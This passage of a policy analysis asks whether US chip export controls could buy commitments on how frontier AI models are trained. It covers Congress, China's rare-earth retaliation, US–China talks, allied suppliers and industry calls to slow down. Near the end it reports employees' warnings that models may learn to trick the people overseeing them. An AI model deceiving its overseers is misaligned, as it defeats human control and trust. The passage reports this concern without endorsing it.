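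The most likely place for such a clause is a bill like the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers that train models above 10^26 operations. Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting it. Her version would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Stricter state laws would remain in force (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Two Democrats and a Republican published an outline of a separate bill in November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

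Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November's elections. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes, so even a united Democratic party would need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin thinks an override would be hard at the current level of concern, unless Congress weakened the rules so much that they were not especially useful. He is more hopeful about attaching measures to bills that Congress has to pass.

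### What else Washington wants for its chips

A buyer weighs the total cost of the seller's demands against the gain from the purchase. If Lab A's gain from American chips, G, is $1.1 billion and Washington's demands for investment, fees and security already cost it a net $1 billion, the remaining $100 million is not enough to cover the $150 million audits.

Recurring fees also make cheating more attractive. Suppose future supply is worth $1 billion to Lab A before fees, and Washington charges $400 million in fees. Losing the supply would then cost Lab A only $600 million, so the chance of detection needed to deter it from cheating rises from 15 to 25 percent. A one-time payment wouldn't have this effect once Lab A had made it.

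The US government has already pursued commercial aims through the H20 revenue share, the Emirates' promise to invest and the investment condition in the draft it withdrew. These aims are easier to promote inside government because an official can show the president a factory or a payment, while a well-supervised training run produces nothing so tangible.

The countries newly covered by the November 2026 rule on remote access face another set of demands. The Commerce Department says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence rules or blacklisting (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). If Washington requires Malaysia to tighten its customs checks to keep its supply of chips, it has less left to offer in exchange for a Malaysian law on AI training.

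Congress is more interested than the White House in using chip controls, but mainly to block sales. Lau and colleagues describe a bipartisan push in November to add chip restrictions to the annual defense act, after a scandal over Huang's relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. One of the bills, a revised AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently bar China from buying the best chips or using them remotely, so Lab B would have nothing to gain from agreeing to audits.

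Huang resigned on 12 November, but Nvidia's board reinstated him eleven days later after Trump lobbied its members. A developer wondering whether Washington would give up a large chip sale over an audit would probably notice how much the president cares about Nvidia, though this doesn't show that Trump would refuse to punish one of its customers.

### China's rare-earth controls

In April 2025, after Trump sharply raised tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare-earth elements and for magnets made from them. Car motors, missiles and many industrial machines use these magnets, and by early June some car factories outside China had stopped production for lack of parts. In late May the United States restricted sales of chip-design software to China. The two governments reached a settlement in London in June. China agreed to approve rare-earth exports, and the United States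 lifted the software restrictions in early July.

When Washington allowed Nvidia to resume H20 chip sales to China in July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said this was part of a deal over rare-earth magnets. Washington had traded chip access for minerals, so it could not trade the same concession again for safer AI training.

The next round began on 29 September 2025, when BIS extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by companies already on it. Ten days later China announced controls on five more rare earths and on some foreign-made goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of the value. China was claiming jurisdiction over goods made in other countries, as the United States does under its foreign direct product rule. It also required case-by-case review of rare earths meant for making advanced chips.

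Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff. After he met Xi Jinping in South Korea on 30 October, China suspended the October controls for a year, and the United States lowered some tariffs and suspended its ownership rule, also for a year. China kept its licensing system from April. The wider truce was due to end on 10 November 2026, but the two governments extended it by two months, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reports that in September they were still discussing American complaints about rare-earth shortages.

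China might not retaliate over a condition that Lab B was free to decline, since Beijing could tell it to decline. China would have more reason to retaliate if the United States cut Lab B off after finding a skipped audit. Suppose American officials think that punishing the breach is worth $500 million, because it would deter other labs, and that it would cost $300 million in lost sales. They would go ahead, but if there were also a 30 percent chance of retaliation that would cost American industry $1 billion, the expected cost would rise to $600 million, and they would probably not punish the breach.

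These numbers are invented, and China doesn't retaliate equally hard against every new restriction. BIS announced its remote access rule on 16 November 2026, two days before the Shenzhen summit where Trump was to meet Xi, and the meeting went ahead. Rare earths also protect Lab A much less than they protect Lab B, because Beijing has little reason to cut off magnets over an audit in Abu Dhabi.

### The US–China dialogue

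On 25 September 2026 the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China on AI's risks and benefits, along with a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Beijing confirmed the agreement the next day but called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Neither government's published description mentions chips or training rules. InfoCom notes that the announcement also didn't specify when the channel would open, which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other.

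Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests could eventually provide a common standard for finished models, but they wouldn't require either country to supervise training in a particular way.

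After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The agreement doesn't appear in any written statement released after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Bessent also said he expected no change in policy on Nvidia's exports. So by late November American officials were discussing AI risks with China and restricting its access to chips, but there was no public sign that they had offered more access in exchange for commitments on AI risks.

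Trump's own position is unclear. Mint, citing Fox News, reports that he said both he and Xi want regulations, but VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation".

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for the channel to work, both governments would first need to require large AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. Chris McGuire, the former US official who criticized the H200 approvals, thought September's limited results might be close to the most the US-China relationship could support. If he is right, a mutual agreement on audits is a long way off, because it would require each country to let the other check its laboratories.

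### Allies after June 2026

When Anthropic withdrew its two newest models in June 2026 to comply with the Commerce Department's order, businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. *Sovereign by necessity* says they had no contractual remedy and argues that dependence on foreign models has become a security risk for every country without a frontier developer. It recommends that these countries negotiate guaranteed access, run models domestically, keep open models as a fallback and pool capacity with their neighbors.

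According to the paper, most countries probably can't train frontier models themselves. By its figures, the cost of training the leading models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. At that rate, a government that can pay for one frontier training run today could, on the same budget, pay for only an eighth to a forty-third of one in three years.

Building national computing capacity may increase dependence on American hardware in the short term, because almost anyone outside China who builds a large data center will fill it with Nvidia chips. But it will also move work from rented chips to owned ones, which a seller cannot take back. Washington would therefore have more customers to bargain with, but a weaker penalty to threaten each of them with.

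Chatham House sees the growth of national AI programs as a response to American unpredictability and calls diversification a "core strategic interest" for like-minded states. The US government has encouraged some of this. According to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), the American delegation to the February 2026 summit promoted American AI exports and argued for rejecting global governance in favor of "real AI sovereignty". It would be awkward for the US government to ask buyers to admit American auditors after selling them chips on that promise.

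Other countries in the supply chain could help or obstruct a scheme. South Korea and the Netherlands may be better placed than Washington to explain a safety condition, because South Korea has its own law on large models and the Netherlands applies the EU's law. South Korea makes most of the high-bandwidth memory, and the Netherlands is home to ASML. Japan's 2025 AI law, by contrast, relies mostly on voluntary cooperation. A Dutch condition on ASML's machines would have to pass through TSMC, Nvidia and perhaps a cloud company before it reached Lab A. The Dutch government could more easily support an American condition, or withhold its help until Washington applied the same rule at home.

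The suppliers have different reasons to cooperate with the United States. Taiwan relies on it for security, and Samsung and SK Hynix need American permission to keep equipping their Chinese factories. Japan and the Netherlands restricted sales of chipmaking machines to China in 2023 after American pressure, but neither has promised to restrict sales for the sake of AI safety.

They also have reasons for caution. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, carmakers ran short of simple chips, and in November the Dutch suspended their order. A government that has been through this will probably want to know who would share the cost of retaliation before it helps enforce audits on Lab B.

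### The calls for slower development

Some of the strongest demands for training rules now come from AI companies. On 30 November 2026 Amodei published a second essay on pacing AI development, which included an outline for legislation. Under this outline, developers would have to assess risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, and would have to admit independent evaluators. They might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Anthropic says it has delayed the first stage of its next model's training by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

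If Congress passed these proposals, the United States would have a domestic standard for the training process. But none of the proposals listed in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* would make chip exports depend on foreign developers meeting the same requirements. On China, Anthropic credits export controls with defending the democracies' lead in compute and wants to keep that lead. Its program would regulate American laboratories and deny chips to Lab B, but it wouldn't necessarily affect how Lab A trains.

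Common Dreams also reports warnings from industry employees that their newest models may become too powerful to control and may learn to trick the people overseeing them. Scalable oversight is meant to solve a similar problem. In November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that researchers would have to depart from the "default path" for humanity to keep control. In the Common Dreams and VOA reports, neither the employees nor Wang asked for conditions on chip exports.

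Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further than Amodei. Their bill would pause training of models above 10^25 operations until a new federal department had set safety rules, and would permanently ban superintelligence. The bill also calls for international agreements to stop other countries from building superintelligence, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Neither the House nor the Senate version has left committee.

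Wiblin comes closest to connecting chips with a later agreement. He thinks stronger export controls and better enforcement against smuggling would improve America's negotiating position if it ever wanted an AI treaty with China. The controls give that leverage only if a negotiator can offer to relax them. If Congress makes the export ban on China permanent, as the AI OVERWATCH Act would, a president who wanted to offer China chips in exchange for audited training would probably have to persuade Congress to change the law first.
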